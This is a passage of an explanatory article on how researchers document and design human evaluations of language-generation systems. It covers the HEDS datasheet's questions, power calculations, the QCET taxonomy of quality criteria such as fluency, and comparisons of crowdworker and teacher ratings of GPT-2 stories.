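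Some options are similar. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve a text's meaning. Compression is meant to shorten the text, and any loss of meaning is a side effect. Summarisation deliberately selects the important content. A program that rewrites medical letters for patients could be any of the three, depending on how its designers wanted it to treat the detail.

Researchers choose languages from ISO 639-1, an international list of fewer than 200. It has no entry for Swiss German and doesn't separate Brazilian from European Portuguese. Researchers can add a missing language under "other", but a data statement describes language varieties much better.

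The output question in version 3.0 seems to contain an editing mistake. Researchers sometimes include human-written texts among the outputs, for example to see how close a summariser comes to a professional editor. Version 2.0 had an output option for such texts. The printed form for version 3.0 instead repeats the "no input" option from the previous question, so researchers have to select "other" for human-written texts.

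### How many outputs and which ones

For question 3.1.1, researchers record how many outputs per system at least one evaluator judged. The summariser group would enter 100, not the 300 summaries or the 900 ratings. If the number varies between systems, researchers explain how and why.

Question 3.1.2 covers how the researchers selected those outputs:

- **Simple random selection:** a script draws 100 articles from the test set.
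- **Stratified random selection:** a script draws at random but keeps certain proportions. If 60% of the test set is sport and 40% is politics, it draws 60 sport articles and 40 political ones.
- **Non-random automatic selection:** a script takes every tenth article, for example.
- **Arbitrary manual selection:** someone picks articles by hand with no particular criteria.
- **Balanced manual selection:** someone picks articles by hand to get a good mix, such as equal numbers from each year.

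The third option is new in version 3.0. Researchers using version 2.0 were told not to call such a selection random, but had no specific option for it. The distinction matters because test sets are often ordered. If the articles are sorted by date, the first 100 may all come from one week and cover the same few events.

The form has no field for the size of the set the sample was drawn from. A group that chose 100 articles out of 120 and one that chose 100 out of 10,000 could give identical answers, although the second group had far more freedom to pick articles that suited its program.

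### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. In the datasheet, Belz and Thomson say that every evaluation experiment should include a power analysis. Researchers enter the method, the resulting power and a link to any code, or "N/A" if they did no analysis. Based on Mei and colleagues' audit, many researchers will probably enter "N/A".

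The earlier estimate for the summarisers, that 100 articles give about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, comes from the approximation

power ≈ Φ(*d*√*n* / *s* − 1.96)

where *d* is the true difference, *s* is its standard deviation from article to article, *n* is the number of articles, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For the summarisers this gives Φ(0.2 × 10 / 1 − 1.96) = Φ(0.04) ≈ 0.52, so a group that did this calculation while planning would enter 0.52. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

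| Assumptions, with 100 articles | Power |
|---|---|
| Difference 0.2, standard deviation 1 | 52% |
| Difference 0.2, standard deviation 0.8 | 71% |
| Difference 0.2, standard deviation 1.5 | 27% |
| Difference 0.5, standard deviation 1 | Over 99% |
| Difference 0.2, standard deviation 1, stricter threshold for three comparisons | 35% |

The last row accounts for the three pairwise comparisons among three programs. Each comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so a cautious group would divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 2.39. It would then need 262 articles instead of 196 to reach 80% power.

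Version 3.0 has no box for the assumed difference or standard deviation, so a reader who sees only "0.52" would have to find these assumptions in the code or the paper. Researchers also answer the power questions once per experiment, although ratings may vary more on one criterion than on another. A group with four criteria should therefore give four figures, or at least say which criterion its figure applies to.

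This calculation treats the three evaluators as fixed, so it estimates how reliably the group would find the difference if the same three people evaluated other articles. To generalise to other people, the group would need to recruit more evaluators, because adding articles would not be enough.

The timing of the power analysis also matters. If researchers calculate power from the observed difference after seeing their results, the calculation gives readers no information beyond what a significance test would provide.

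### Collecting the judgments

The last ten questions in part three cover preregistration and the conditions under which the evaluators worked. Researchers name the medium, such as a paper form, a Google form or Mechanical Turk. They link to a copy of the interface and describe what evaluators could see during each judgment. That description is a good place to record anything a screenshot can't show, such as whether the summaries appeared in random order.

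Researchers tick the quality-check methods they used and then describe them. The options include requiring native speakers, checking responses by hand, using a script to find bad scores on outputs known to be good, and excluding whole evaluators or individual ratings.

Excluding a single evaluator can change which program wins. Suppose the three evaluators gave the top program average scores of 4.8, 4.1 and 4.0, and the runner-up 4.0, 4.15 and 4.15. The overall means are 4.3 and 4.1, as in the invented paper. Without the first evaluator, they become 4.05 and 4.15, and the runner-up wins. A tick next to "excluded" doesn't tell readers enough to judge whether that exclusion was fair, so the description needs to include the rule, when the researchers chose it, and how many people or ratings it removed.

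Versions 2.0 and 3.0 also treat exclusions differently when counting evaluators. In version 2.0, researchers entered everyone who took part, while in version 3.0 they leave out anyone whose judgments they excluded. A study that recruited 20 people and excluded four would report 20 evaluators in version 2.0 and 16 in version 3.0.

Researchers record whether evaluators had to work at a specific time, finish each judgment or the whole task within a time limit, or do everything in one sitting. They also record whether evaluators were told they could ask questions or give feedback.

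The options for the setting are a place the evaluator chooses, a laboratory, a real-life situation, and a situation designed to resemble real life. A customer rating a live chat on a company's website is in a real-life situation. Someone testing a navigation program with a destination picked by the researchers is in a simulated one. Unless evaluators chose where to work, researchers also state whether conditions were the same for everyone and describe any variation. Version 2.0 let researchers omit this description for evaluators who chose their own place, although their conditions may differ a lot, for example if one reads on a phone and another on a large monitor.

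The datasheet has no separate question for how many evaluators judged each item, which is an important number. If a sheet lists 100 outputs per system and three evaluators, each output may have had three ratings or only one. In *The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) used completed sheets to compare four published experiments with their repeats. The number of scores per item was the only property in their table without a HEDS question number.

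### Part of a completed sheet

Suppose the summariser group took the first 100 articles of its test set and sent the evaluators a link to an online form. Part of its sheet might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1.1.2 Experiment | Fluency ratings of three news summarisers, in the main results table |
| 1.2 Resources | No resources shared |
| 2.1 Input | Text: document |
| 2.2 Output | Text: multiple sentences |
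| 2.3 Task | Summarisation |
| 2.4 and 2.5 Languages | English for both input and output |
| 3.1.1 Outputs per system | 100 |
| 3.1.2 Selection | Non-random automatic selection |
| 3.1.3.1 to 3.1.3.3 Power | N/A |
| 3.2.1 Number of evaluators | 3 |
| 3.3.2 Medium | Online form |
| 3.3.3.1 Quality checks | None |
| 3.3.5 Timing | None of the listed limits; evaluators worked at their own pace |
| 3.3.7 Setting | A place of the evaluators' own choosing |
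| 3.3.8 Variation in conditions | Evaluators used their own devices; we did not record which |
| 4.3.1.1 Name of criterion | Fluency |
| 4.3.2 Definition shown to evaluators | No definition given |

Most of these answers take a few seconds to give, and a reviewer could immediately use them to question the result. The group took its articles from the start of the test set, didn't plan a sample size or check any responses, and let each evaluator decide what fluency meant.

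### Versions and difficulties

Shimorina and Belz released version 1.0 of the datasheet in March 2021. Its first large trial was ReproGen, a shared task in which teams repeated published human evaluations. Both the original authors and the teams repeating their work completed datasheets. Researchers also used the datasheet three times elsewhere.

These users found most of the form straightforward but time-consuming. They had trouble with statistical power, partly because power calculations were still new in language processing. They also struggled with the questions about quality criteria and with repeating them for each criterion. Shimorina and Belz mostly blamed their own documentation, which had not explained the ideas behind the questions well enough.

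Version 2.0, published in May 2022, kept the five parts and added explanations, especially for the criteria. Shimorina and Belz give its length as 29 questions plus 17 per criterion, although there are 28 numbered questions outside part four. They also planned a tool to help with power calculations, as well as a shorter form that would take half the effort.

Belz and Thomson (2024) posted the preprint of *HEDS 3.0* in December 2024, and the published version followed in the summer of 2025. For an experiment with four criteria, the form grew from 96 numbered questions in version 2.0 to 125 in version 3.0.

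Most of the growth comes from splitting questions that covered several things. In version 2.0, for example, a single list covered the evaluators' expertise and pay, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any were authors. Researchers were supposed to tick four boxes and could easily miss one. Version 3.0 has a separate question for each. The single box for contact details became six, which accounts for five of the 13 extra general questions. The work of filling in the datasheet therefore grew less than the number of questions did.

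In response to new questions, researchers report how consistently each evaluator judged the same item on different occasions, separately from agreement between evaluators. They also match their name for each criterion to a standard name.

Version 3.0 replaced the earlier Google form with a web tool that opens a new tab for each criterion and counts blank fields and invalid combinations of answers. The tool can't detect a plausible answer that is false. It stores answers only in the user's browser, so researchers have to download the sheet to keep or share it. The download is a machine-readable JSON file, which a script converts into an appendix for a paper.

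### Three uses

Belz and Thomson would prefer researchers to complete the sheet before the experiment, once the design is final, and submit it as part of a preregistration. After that, the design should stay fixed, but researchers can still update the sheet if something unforeseen happens, such as an evaluator dropping out. Readers can see what changed only if a registry has kept the original.

A sheet can't be complete at this stage, because nobody knows the agreement scores. It also isn't a full preregistration, because the group would list its significance tests but the sheet has no question about the group's hypothesis, for instance that the first program writes more fluently than the second.

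The second use is reporting, where researchers attach the completed sheet to the paper as an appendix or supplementary file. This keeps the details available without taking up space in the main text. The JSON version also lets software compare many experiments.

The third use of the datasheet is to specify a reproduction. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), a report on the successor to ReproGen, sets out the procedure. Each laboratory plans the repeat and obtains ethical approval. It then completes a HEDS sheet, identifies the original results it will compare, and runs the experiment exactly as the sheet describes.

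This works only as far as the original details are available. In earlier rounds, the organisers tried to resolve every uncertainty about the original experiments, but this proved infeasible. In later rounds, the laboratories proposed solutions for anything still unclear, and the organisers chose one for every laboratory repeating that experiment to use. Two repeats that follow the same sheet can then match each other even where nobody knows exactly what the original researchers did.

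Sheets also help identify differences between the original study and the repeat when an exact repeat isn't possible. One ReproGen team repeated an evaluation of computer-written Dutch football reports. The original evaluators, people on a university campus, filled in paper forms in one sitting, with no quality checks. The new evaluators used an online form in their own time, and some knew the researchers. The team also checked the responses and replaced one participant's entry. Despite these differences, the results matched the original more closely than in the other three pairs of studies. The sheets helped the organisers list possible causes of a discrepancy, but could not show which differences mattered.

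### Would two people complete it alike?

HEDS makes experiments comparable only if different people describe the same experiment in the same way. A direct test would have two people each complete a sheet from the same records and measure their agreement on each question. The shared tasks offer only indirect evidence. In 2021, each pair of sheets described an original experiment and its repeat, so a difference between the sheets could come from the experiments themselves or from how someone understood the question. The organisers had to correct a few entries after checking them against the papers.

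Two tables in the 2025 report cover the same six experiments and classify each one's quality criterion in three ways. Of the 18 classifications, 17 match. The exception is from an experiment on whether a rewritten sentence preserved the original meaning, where the criterion is classified as form in one table and content in the other. "Form" is probably the mistake, because the HEDS instructions use meaning preservation as an example of a content criterion. The 17 matches are only weak evidence of consistency, since the same team produced both tables and may have copied one from the other. Two members of that team designed version 3.0, so less experienced users are likely to make more mistakes of this kind.

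Some of the wording is also ambiguous. In version 3.0, one option on whether evaluators could ask questions is labelled as covering questions "during the evaluation", but its explanation describes questions before the evaluation starts. The next option also covers questions during the evaluation. Two researchers who ran identical experiments could tick different boxes if one read the explanation and the other read only the label.

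## Quality criteria and task instructions

The summariser group recorded on its sheet that its criterion was fluency and that it had given the evaluators no definition, so each evaluator had to decide what the word meant. In *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems*, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) list questions such an evaluator might have, including whether a grammatical text is always fluent, whether it also has to make sense, and whether Americans find American English more fluent than British English. If three evaluators answer these questions differently, a mean score of 4.3 combines ratings of different things.

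A definition would help the evaluators, but researchers also disagree about what fluency is.

### 204 names for 71 criteria

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 578 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the main conference on natural language generation and the European workshop that later merged with it. They found 165 with a human evaluation. Counting each criterion in each paper separately, they had 478 evaluations.

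For each evaluation in the papers they reviewed, Howcroft and colleagues copied out the criterion's name, its definition and the question put to the evaluators, where the paper gave them. They then described in their own words what they thought the evaluators had actually judged, grouped similar evaluations, and gave each group one "normalised" name. The papers used 204 different names for criteria, which the grouping reduced to 71.

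"Fluency" had 15 meanings, more than any other name. These meanings included grammaticality, readability, humanlikeness and several combinations of criteria. The published list contains one combination twice, so the true number may be 14. "Readability" had ten meanings, "coherence" eight and "clarity" four. Fluency was one of the most common names in the papers, but Howcroft and colleagues judged that only 17 of the 478 evaluations measured what they call fluency, which is how well a text flows, and that 39 measured grammaticality.

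Papers can also use different names for the same criterion. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, found four papers that measured how useful a text was for completing a task. The papers called this dialogue efficiency, usefulness, task completion and productivity.

Readers often had little else to go on:

| Missing from the paper | Evaluations, out of 478 | Share |
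|---|---|---|
| Question or prompt shown to evaluators | 311 | 65% |
| Definition of the criterion | 279 | 58% |
| Name of the criterion | 98 | 21% |

These gaps also made the survey less reliable. In a test on ten papers, nine coders working alone agreed on the normalised criterion with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12. The five who agreed best with the others reached 0.25. On the type of data collected, such as ranks or counts, alpha was 0.52 for all nine and 0.73 for the best five. Howcroft and colleagues revised their guidelines once more after this test but did not report another test. They attribute the low agreement partly to missing information and partly to coders matching one name to several criteria, which makes an exact match less likely.

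Another team would therefore probably get different totals from 71 and 15. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact totals, because even if "fluency" had only seven meanings, readers couldn't tell from the word what a study measured.

Even in the final round, the coders took 25 to 30 minutes to find the details of a single paper. In response, Howcroft and colleagues listed the minimum that authors should report: the system's task, its inputs and outputs, the name and definition of each criterion, the rating instrument, and the exact instructions and questions. They called for a fuller evaluation sheet based on this list. The HEDS questions about systems and about how evaluators respond come largely from the survey's coding scheme.

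### Criterion, measure and method

Researchers often define a criterion by describing how they tested it. One paper in Belz, Mille and Howcroft's collection defined "productivity" by comparing how much text a translator could translate in a given time with how much machine output the same person could edit. The quality in question was simply how good the translations were, and the time saved was a way of measuring it. To keep the two apart, Belz, Mille and Howcroft divide an evaluation into layers:

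quality criterion + evaluation mode = evaluation measure

evaluation measure + experimental design = evaluation method

The criterion is the quality being evaluated. The mode covers three basic choices about how to assess it, and the design covers everything else, such as the number of evaluators, the scale and the instructions. In the invented experiment, the criterion is fluency, and the measure is people's opinion of the fluency of individual summaries. The method consists of this measure plus the 100 articles, the three evaluators, the online form and the scale from 1 to 5.

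In part four of HEDS, researchers first classify the criterion by three properties, each with three options:

| Property | Option | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of quality | Correctness | There is a general rule for what makes an output perfect | Grammaticality: a perfect text has no grammatical errors |
| | Goodness | People can say which of two outputs is better, but no general rule defines a perfect one | Fluency: a text with no awkward phrases could still flow better |
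| | Feature | More of the property may be better or worse, depending on the use | Specificity |
| Aspect of the output | Form | Only how the text says something matters | Grammaticality: a grammatical sentence can be nonsense |
| | Content | Only what the text says matters | Meaning preservation |
| | Both | The output counts as a whole | Usefulness |
| Frame of reference | None | Evaluators need only the output | Poeticness |
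| | Input | Evaluators compare the output with what the system received | Answerability: whether the source text answers a generated question |
| | Outside source | Evaluators compare the output with something outside the system | Factual accuracy, checked against knowledge of the world |

A criterion's type can depend on how the system is used. Humour is a feature because it suits a story but not a nursing report. Fluency is normally a goodness criterion, but a reviewer of the 2020 paper pointed out that less fluency might be better in expressionist poetry, where it would become a feature.

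Researchers then record the mode, which also has three properties. One is whether the assessment is objective, meaning that repeating it on the same output should give the same result, as with counting mouse clicks, or subjective, meaning that it relies on opinions or preferences. Another is whether it is intrinsic, considering only the output, or extrinsic, measuring an effect on something else, such as how well a user performs a task. For example, one study in the 2020 paper timed how long people took to read a text, and another asked them how easy it was to read. Belz, Mille and Howcroft consider the criterion the same in both studies, but they class the first measure as objective and extrinsic and the second as subjective and intrinsic.

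The third property is whether the assessment is absolute, meaning evaluators see outputs from one system at a time, or relative, meaning they see outputs from several systems together. In a relative assessment, evaluators usually rank the outputs or pick the best, but they don't have to. In the emotional-support study *MindTailor*, evaluators scored each of four replies to a post separately on a 5-point scale. If all four were on the screen together, the assessment was still relative under the HEDS definition.

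Each of the three criterion properties has three options, which gives 27 groups of criteria. Combining these with the eight possible modes gives 216 kinds of measure. If the answers about the criterion differ between two experiments, the experiments measured different things, provided that both groups of researchers answered correctly. Identical answers don't prove that the experiments measured the same thing. For example, grammaticality and spelling accuracy belong to the same group because both concern correctness of form, judged from the output alone, but a text can pass one test and fail the other.

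### Two tests of fluency

Two papers from 2020 show how the classification works. Yu and colleagues evaluated a program that writes questions, and Van de Cruys evaluated one that writes poems. Both reported fluency scores. Belz, Mille and Howcroft classify the two tests as follows:

| | Yu and colleagues | Van de Cruys |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation in the paper | "judging the question fluency" | "is the poem grammatical and syntactically well-formed?" |
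| Type of quality | Goodness | Correctness |
| Aspect | Form | Form |
| Frame of reference | None | None |
| Mode | Subjective, absolute, intrinsic | Subjective, absolute, intrinsic |

Only one of the six answers differs, but it can change which system wins. Suppose that two programs summarise the same article:

- **Program A:** "The council met on Monday. The council discussed the bridge. The council approved the bridge. The bridge will open in May."
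- **Program B:** "At Monday's meeting, the council approved the bridge, which open in May."

Results reported as "fluency" could favour either A or B, depending on what the evaluator judges. An evaluator who applies Van de Cruys's test should prefer A, because B contains a grammatical error, but one who judges how well the text flows would probably prefer B, since A is repetitive and choppy.

The classification of Yu and colleagues' test is less certain because they report little beyond the criterion's name. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) acknowledge in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* that they might classify it differently if they could see the question the evaluators were asked. If that question was about grammar, the two tests measured the same thing after all.

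The same uncertainty affects research on automatic metrics. Many studies have compared human ratings with BLEU, a metric that scores a text by its overlap with human-written reference texts. Some have concluded that BLEU is unreliable because it doesn't consistently match human ratings of fluency. Belz, Mille and Howcroft object that nobody can tell whether this is true while studies use "fluency" as the name for different things they measure.

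### Exact wording and presentation

Researchers paste into the datasheet the exact definition of the quality criterion and the question they gave evaluators, or state that they gave none. They also record the number of points on the scale, the possible values and how the scale appeared, for instance as buttons or a slider. A slider that can return 100 values counts as a 100-point scale even if it looks continuous. Researchers also record the form of the response. "How fluent is this text?" asks for a direct rating, "This text is fluent" for agreement or disagreement, and "Which text is more fluent?" for a comparison.

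When a paper paraphrases the question evaluators were asked, it can lose details that matter. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar give the example of a computer-written pun, "Becoming a vegetarian is a big missed steak". Evaluators could be asked whether it is humorous, or whether it is humorous because "missed steak" sounds like "mistake". A paper might report either result as "humour", but someone who finds the pun funny for another reason could answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

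Recording the exact wording also lets readers see when a question covers several criteria. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 evaluations whose question mentioned at least two, for example one that explained fluency by asking how grammatical and readable a text was. They cite evidence that such questions produce more varied answers, because people weight the parts differently. An evaluator who reads a clumsy but grammatical text cannot show which part lowered the score.

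Hämäläinen and Alnajjar describe an experiment they ran with colleagues in which two ways of evaluating the same kind of poems gave opposite results. A separate program converted ten computer-written poems from standard Finnish into dialects. In the first evaluation, people rated the poems, mostly on a 5-point scale, for qualities such as understandability, language and how much they liked them. The standard versions scored higher on every measure, and poems in dialects further from standard Finnish scored lower. In the second, people saw a dialect poem beside its standard version and chose which one they associated with various qualities. They more often chose the dialect version as original, creative and like a poem.

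The two evaluations conflict most directly on whether the texts seemed like poems. The standard versions did better on a yes/no question about this in the first evaluation, but the dialect versions did better in the side-by-side comparison. Running only one of these evaluations could have led to either conclusion about dialect, depending on which was used.

But the experiment can't show that wording alone made the difference, because the second evaluation also changed the response format, what people could see, and most of the qualities they judged. It was also small, with five people judging each poem or pair. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to keep the poems, scale and layout the same, randomly assign evaluators to one of two questions, and compare the scores. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar cite survey research from other fields in which small changes to a question altered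 the answers, including work on how people report their expectations of inflation. Wording probably affects judgments of generated text too.

The layout can influence judgments even when the question stays the same. A mediocre text may look much better next to a bad one, so evaluators could score it differently depending on what they read just before. Researchers can reduce this effect by shuffling the texts, or at least keep it consistent by using the same order for everyone. Hardly any of the 23 papers on creative text that Hämäläinen and Alnajjar surveyed discussed it. Most didn't include the actual questions, and none described testing the questionnaire before the main evaluation.

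### Standard names and QCET

Readers can work out what a study measured from the exact question evaluators were asked, but doing this for hundreds of studies takes a long time. Belz and Thomson therefore added a box to HEDS 3.0 for the quality criterion's standard name, which researchers can take from QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy).

In *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) built QCET by revising the 71 criteria from the 2020 survey and then surveying another 120 papers from all areas of language processing. Those papers contained 455 evaluations, bringing the total to 933. The paper lists 114 criteria, although the longer version from September 2025 has 111. The new surveys added only 19 criteria, nearly all of them from automatic metrics. This suggests that QCET already covered most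 of what people are asked to judge, though the same team decided what counted as new.

Designers find the criterion behind an evaluation by asking, "What does this evaluation consider a better system to be?" In one study, eight people booked flights through a dialogue system. In another, 200 people used two search engines to look for information. Both studies measured how long the task took, so a better system is one that lets users finish faster. In QCET, this criterion is called Task Completion Speed. The number of users and the type of task are part of the evaluation's design, not the criterion.

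QCET uses the same three criterion properties as HEDS, but arranges them as a tree and adds a fourth frame of reference for comparisons with target outputs, such as the reference texts that BLEU needs. Each entry has a definition, examples from published papers, sample questions for evaluators and a code that shows its position in the tree. Grammaticality is QOC-f-1, where the letters stand for quality, output in its own right, correctness and form, and the 1 identifies the entry within that branch.

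To map Van de Cruys's "fluency" to QCET, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Collect the name, the definition, and the question or instructions given to evaluators. If they conflict, the question and instructions take priority.
2. State what makes a system better. Here, a better system writes poems with fewer grammatical errors.
3. Choose the frame of reference. Evaluators need only the poem.
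4. Choose the type of quality. A poem without errors is perfect by this standard, so the type is correctness.
5. Choose the aspect. Grammar belongs to form.
6. Compare the entries in that branch and choose Grammaticality.

HEDS 3.0 has a longer order of priority for the first step: the question, the interface, the definition, any training and, last, the name. The summariser group gave no definition. If its question was "How fluent is this summary?", it would have to enter "Fluency" as the standard name. That name would match the question, but the evaluators could still have been rating grammar.

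Even careful researchers can find it hard to choose an entry. In *QCET*, a paper on the interactive version of the taxonomy, Belz, Mille and colleagues admit that the original list was unwieldy and took a long time to learn. The designers' own classifications have also varied. A third 2020 paper, by Pan and colleagues, defined a fluent question as one that "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic". Belz, Mille and Howcroft divided this definition into three parts, all concerning correctness, and thought evaluators needed outside knowledge to judge one of them. In the 2020 survey's list of 71 criteria, which two of these three researchers later developed into QCET, the same definition is classified as Grammaticality plus Coherence, and Coherence concerns goodness and is judged from the text alone.

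### Meaning preservation as a hard case

Even a familiar criterion such as meaning preservation can be classified inconsistently. The 2025 ReproNLP report by Belz and colleagues classifies one experiment on it as evaluating form in one table and content in another, and a third table lists the criterion as "semantic similarity". The experiment tested systems by Reif and colleagues that rewrite a sentence in a different style. Evaluators compared each new sentence with the original and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well it preserved the meaning.

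For meaning preservation in style transfer, the answer should be content, as in the HEDS example. A style-transfer system is meant to change the wording, so an evaluator shouldn't mark it down for doing so. The report also classifies its two other experiments on meaning preservation as content.

A slip like this could mislead anyone looking for patterns in the classifications. The larger table covers 26 experiments from three years of ReproNLP, and only three of them are about form. Moving Reif and colleagues' experiment into that group would increase its size by a third.

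The type of quality is harder to settle. Both ReproNLP tables class all the meaning-preservation experiments as goodness, but their agreement doesn't show that this is right. Belz, Mille and Howcroft had classed very similar criteria, such as "content preservation", as correctness, because a perfect output keeps all the content of the input. The same reasoning appears in HEDS 3.0's example of semantic completeness. Under that definition, correctness seems better for Reif and colleagues' experiment too. Goodness is easier to defend under QCET's newer definition, because correctness there depends on errors that people can count, and a general impression of similar meaning doesn't involve counting errors.

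Even the correct classification leaves part of the measurement unclear. Suppose a system is asked to make "The soup was cold" more dramatic and writes "The soup was as cold as a grave, and my heart sank." The output keeps the basic fact but adds the diner's disappointment. One evaluator might treat the disappointment as part of the dramatic style and give 90, while another might treat it as added meaning and give 50. The 2025 paper on QCET says that researchers need to tell evaluators how finely to compare meanings. A datasheet's reader would have to look for that instruction in the definition or the question, because the classification "content" doesn't include it.

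QCET could prevent some of these mistakes. Each entry has a standard name and fixed properties, so researchers who choose the right entry can copy its type, aspect and frame of reference. But the entries aren't always consistent. HEDS 3.0 gives coherence as an example of a criterion about both form and content, and Shimorina and Belz explained in version 2.0 that faults in either can make a text less coherent. The QCET paper repeats this explanation, but Coherence has the code QOG-c-3, which puts it under content. A researcher who followed the HEDS example and one who copied the properties from QCET would tick different boxes for the same experiment.

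### Differences between tasks

A more basic objection is that standard names may hide differences between tasks. A fragment such as "Rain. Then nothing." could be a strong line in a poem but a poor sentence in a weather forecast. If experiments on poems and forecasts both use the standard name "Fluency", a reader may think their scores are comparable. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar doubt that a single fixed framework can cover everything that matters in creative text.

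On a HEDS sheet, the standard name appears alongside the researchers' own name, definition and question, and does not replace any of them. Under QCET, two well-designed evaluations of the same criterion are expected to agree on which of two systems is better if both use the same systems, task and data. QCET does not claim that a score of 4.2 for poems means the same as 4.2 for weather forecasts.

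This does not fully answer the objection, because someone still has to decide which differences belong to the criterion and which to the design. It seems reasonable to treat the flight bookings and web searches as tests of the same thing, since most people want to finish both quickly. Fluency is a harder case, because readers want different things from the language of poems and forecasts. Belz, Mille and Howcroft left open whether 27 broad criteria could serve every purpose if researchers adapted them to each task. They thought this might work for correctness and goodness, but saw almost no limit to the number of possible features.

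Standard lists could also influence what researchers measure. Someone planning an evaluation might pick a familiar entry and copy its sample question, even if the system's users care about something else. Howcroft and colleagues warned that their 71 criteria were not ready to use as is, and wanted a standard set to draw on research in other fields, such as work on readability. QCET's designers instead took their criteria from existing practice in language processing, because they thought it would be hard to justify telling researchers what to measure. They kept a possible new criterion only if they could find a published example. An important quality that nobody has tested would therefore be missing, although the taxonomy is designed to allow new entries.

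The list, used carefully, can make a vague aim more precise. The QCET paper describes a company that wants short descriptions of holiday accommodation, and might want them to have good language, the main selling points and few mistakes. Researchers who evaluated such a system divided these aims into five criteria: grammaticality, informativeness, clarity, consistency with the input, and the absence of added information. The last two are easy to confuse. A description that changes a "sea view" to a "garden view" contradicts the input, while one that mentions a swimming pool missing from the input adds information. If evaluators had rated only "accuracy", the company couldn't have told which problem to fix.

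For a poetry experiment, researchers could enter "Fluency" as the standard name and state in the definition they give evaluators that deliberate fragments are acceptable. Anyone who reads the whole sheet would see how this test differs from a fluency test for weather forecasts, but a script that compares only standard names would match the two.

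## Who the evaluators are

Two groups of people can read the same definition of fluency and still give a text different scores. HEDS therefore has eight questions about the evaluators themselves:

| Question | What researchers enter | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2.1 | Number of evaluators whose judgments count in the results | Whole number |
| 3.2.2.1 | Whether the evaluators are domain experts | Fixed choice |
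| 3.2.2.2 | Whether they received money, another reward or nothing | Fixed choice |
| 3.2.2.3 | Whether the researchers already knew any of them | Fixed choice |
| 3.2.2.4 | Whether any of the researchers running the experiment took part as evaluators | Fixed choice |
| 3.2.3 | How the researchers recruited them | Free text |
| 3.2.4 | What training or practice they had | Free text |
| 3.2.5 | Any other known characteristics, with numbers for each subgroup | Free text |

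Elsewhere on the form, researchers name the platform, such as Mechanical Turk, under 3.3.2, and tick a box under 3.3.3.1 if they made sure all evaluators were native speakers. Belz and Thomson's form has no separate question on how well non-native speakers know the language, so researchers have to remember to describe this under 3.2.5.

### How many people

Evaluators differ in how strict they are and in what they like. An evaluator who is equally strict with every program doesn't change how the programs rank, but one who dislikes long sentences may change the ranking by marking down one program more than another. The same is true of a biased LLM judge.

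Suppose that the 0.2-point gap between the top two summarisers varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.3, as well as from article to article with the earlier standard deviation of 1. For *m* evaluators and *n* articles, the standard error of the gap is then roughly

√(0.3² / *m* + 1² / *n*)

| Evaluators | Articles | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
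| 10 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

With three evaluators and 100 articles, the uncertainty is as large as the gap itself, and ten times as many articles hardly reduce it.

On crowdsourcing platforms, the total number of evaluators can be misleading because some people do far more work than others. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports that, in one set of experiments, most workers rated only one or two stories while a very few rated more than half of them. Suppose that three of 60 evaluators split half the ratings equally and the other 57 split the rest equally. If *p* is each person's share of the ratings, the effective number of evaluators is 1 / Σ*p*², or about 11. Researchers should therefore record how many ratings each person gave as well as the total number of evaluators.

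### Crowdworkers and teachers

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2008 claim that a small number of crowdworkers could replace one expert. Karpinska and colleagues tested whether this was true for evaluating stories.

In one study, researchers took 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story by a forum user, and used a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to generate stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three English teachers then rated all 400 stories. They rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, without being told that a machine had written the second set.

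| Evaluators and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, human stories only (three separate days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Crowdworkers, GPT-2 stories only | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowdworkers shown both side by side: human stories | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowdworkers shown both side by side: GPT-2 stories | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
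| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Crowdworkers who saw only one kind of story gave both kinds similar scores. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar.

One passage in the paper makes the teachers look harsher than they were, because it compares their scores for GPT-2 stories with the crowdworkers' scores for human stories. On coherence, it compares the teachers' 3.73 with the crowdworkers' 4.11, but the crowdworkers gave GPT-2 stories 3.82. The two groups therefore barely differed on the coherence of GPT-2 stories, though they differed a lot on relevance.

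Expertise may also explain less of the result than it first seems. Every teacher rated both human and generated stories, while each crowdworker in the separate experiments saw only one kind. When other crowdworkers saw both side by side, they preferred the human stories too, by 0.44 points on coherence and 0.79 on relevance. The teachers' gaps were larger (0.65 and 1.28), but some of their advantage probably came from having something to compare. They also had more practice. All three said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most crowdworkers rated fewer than that.

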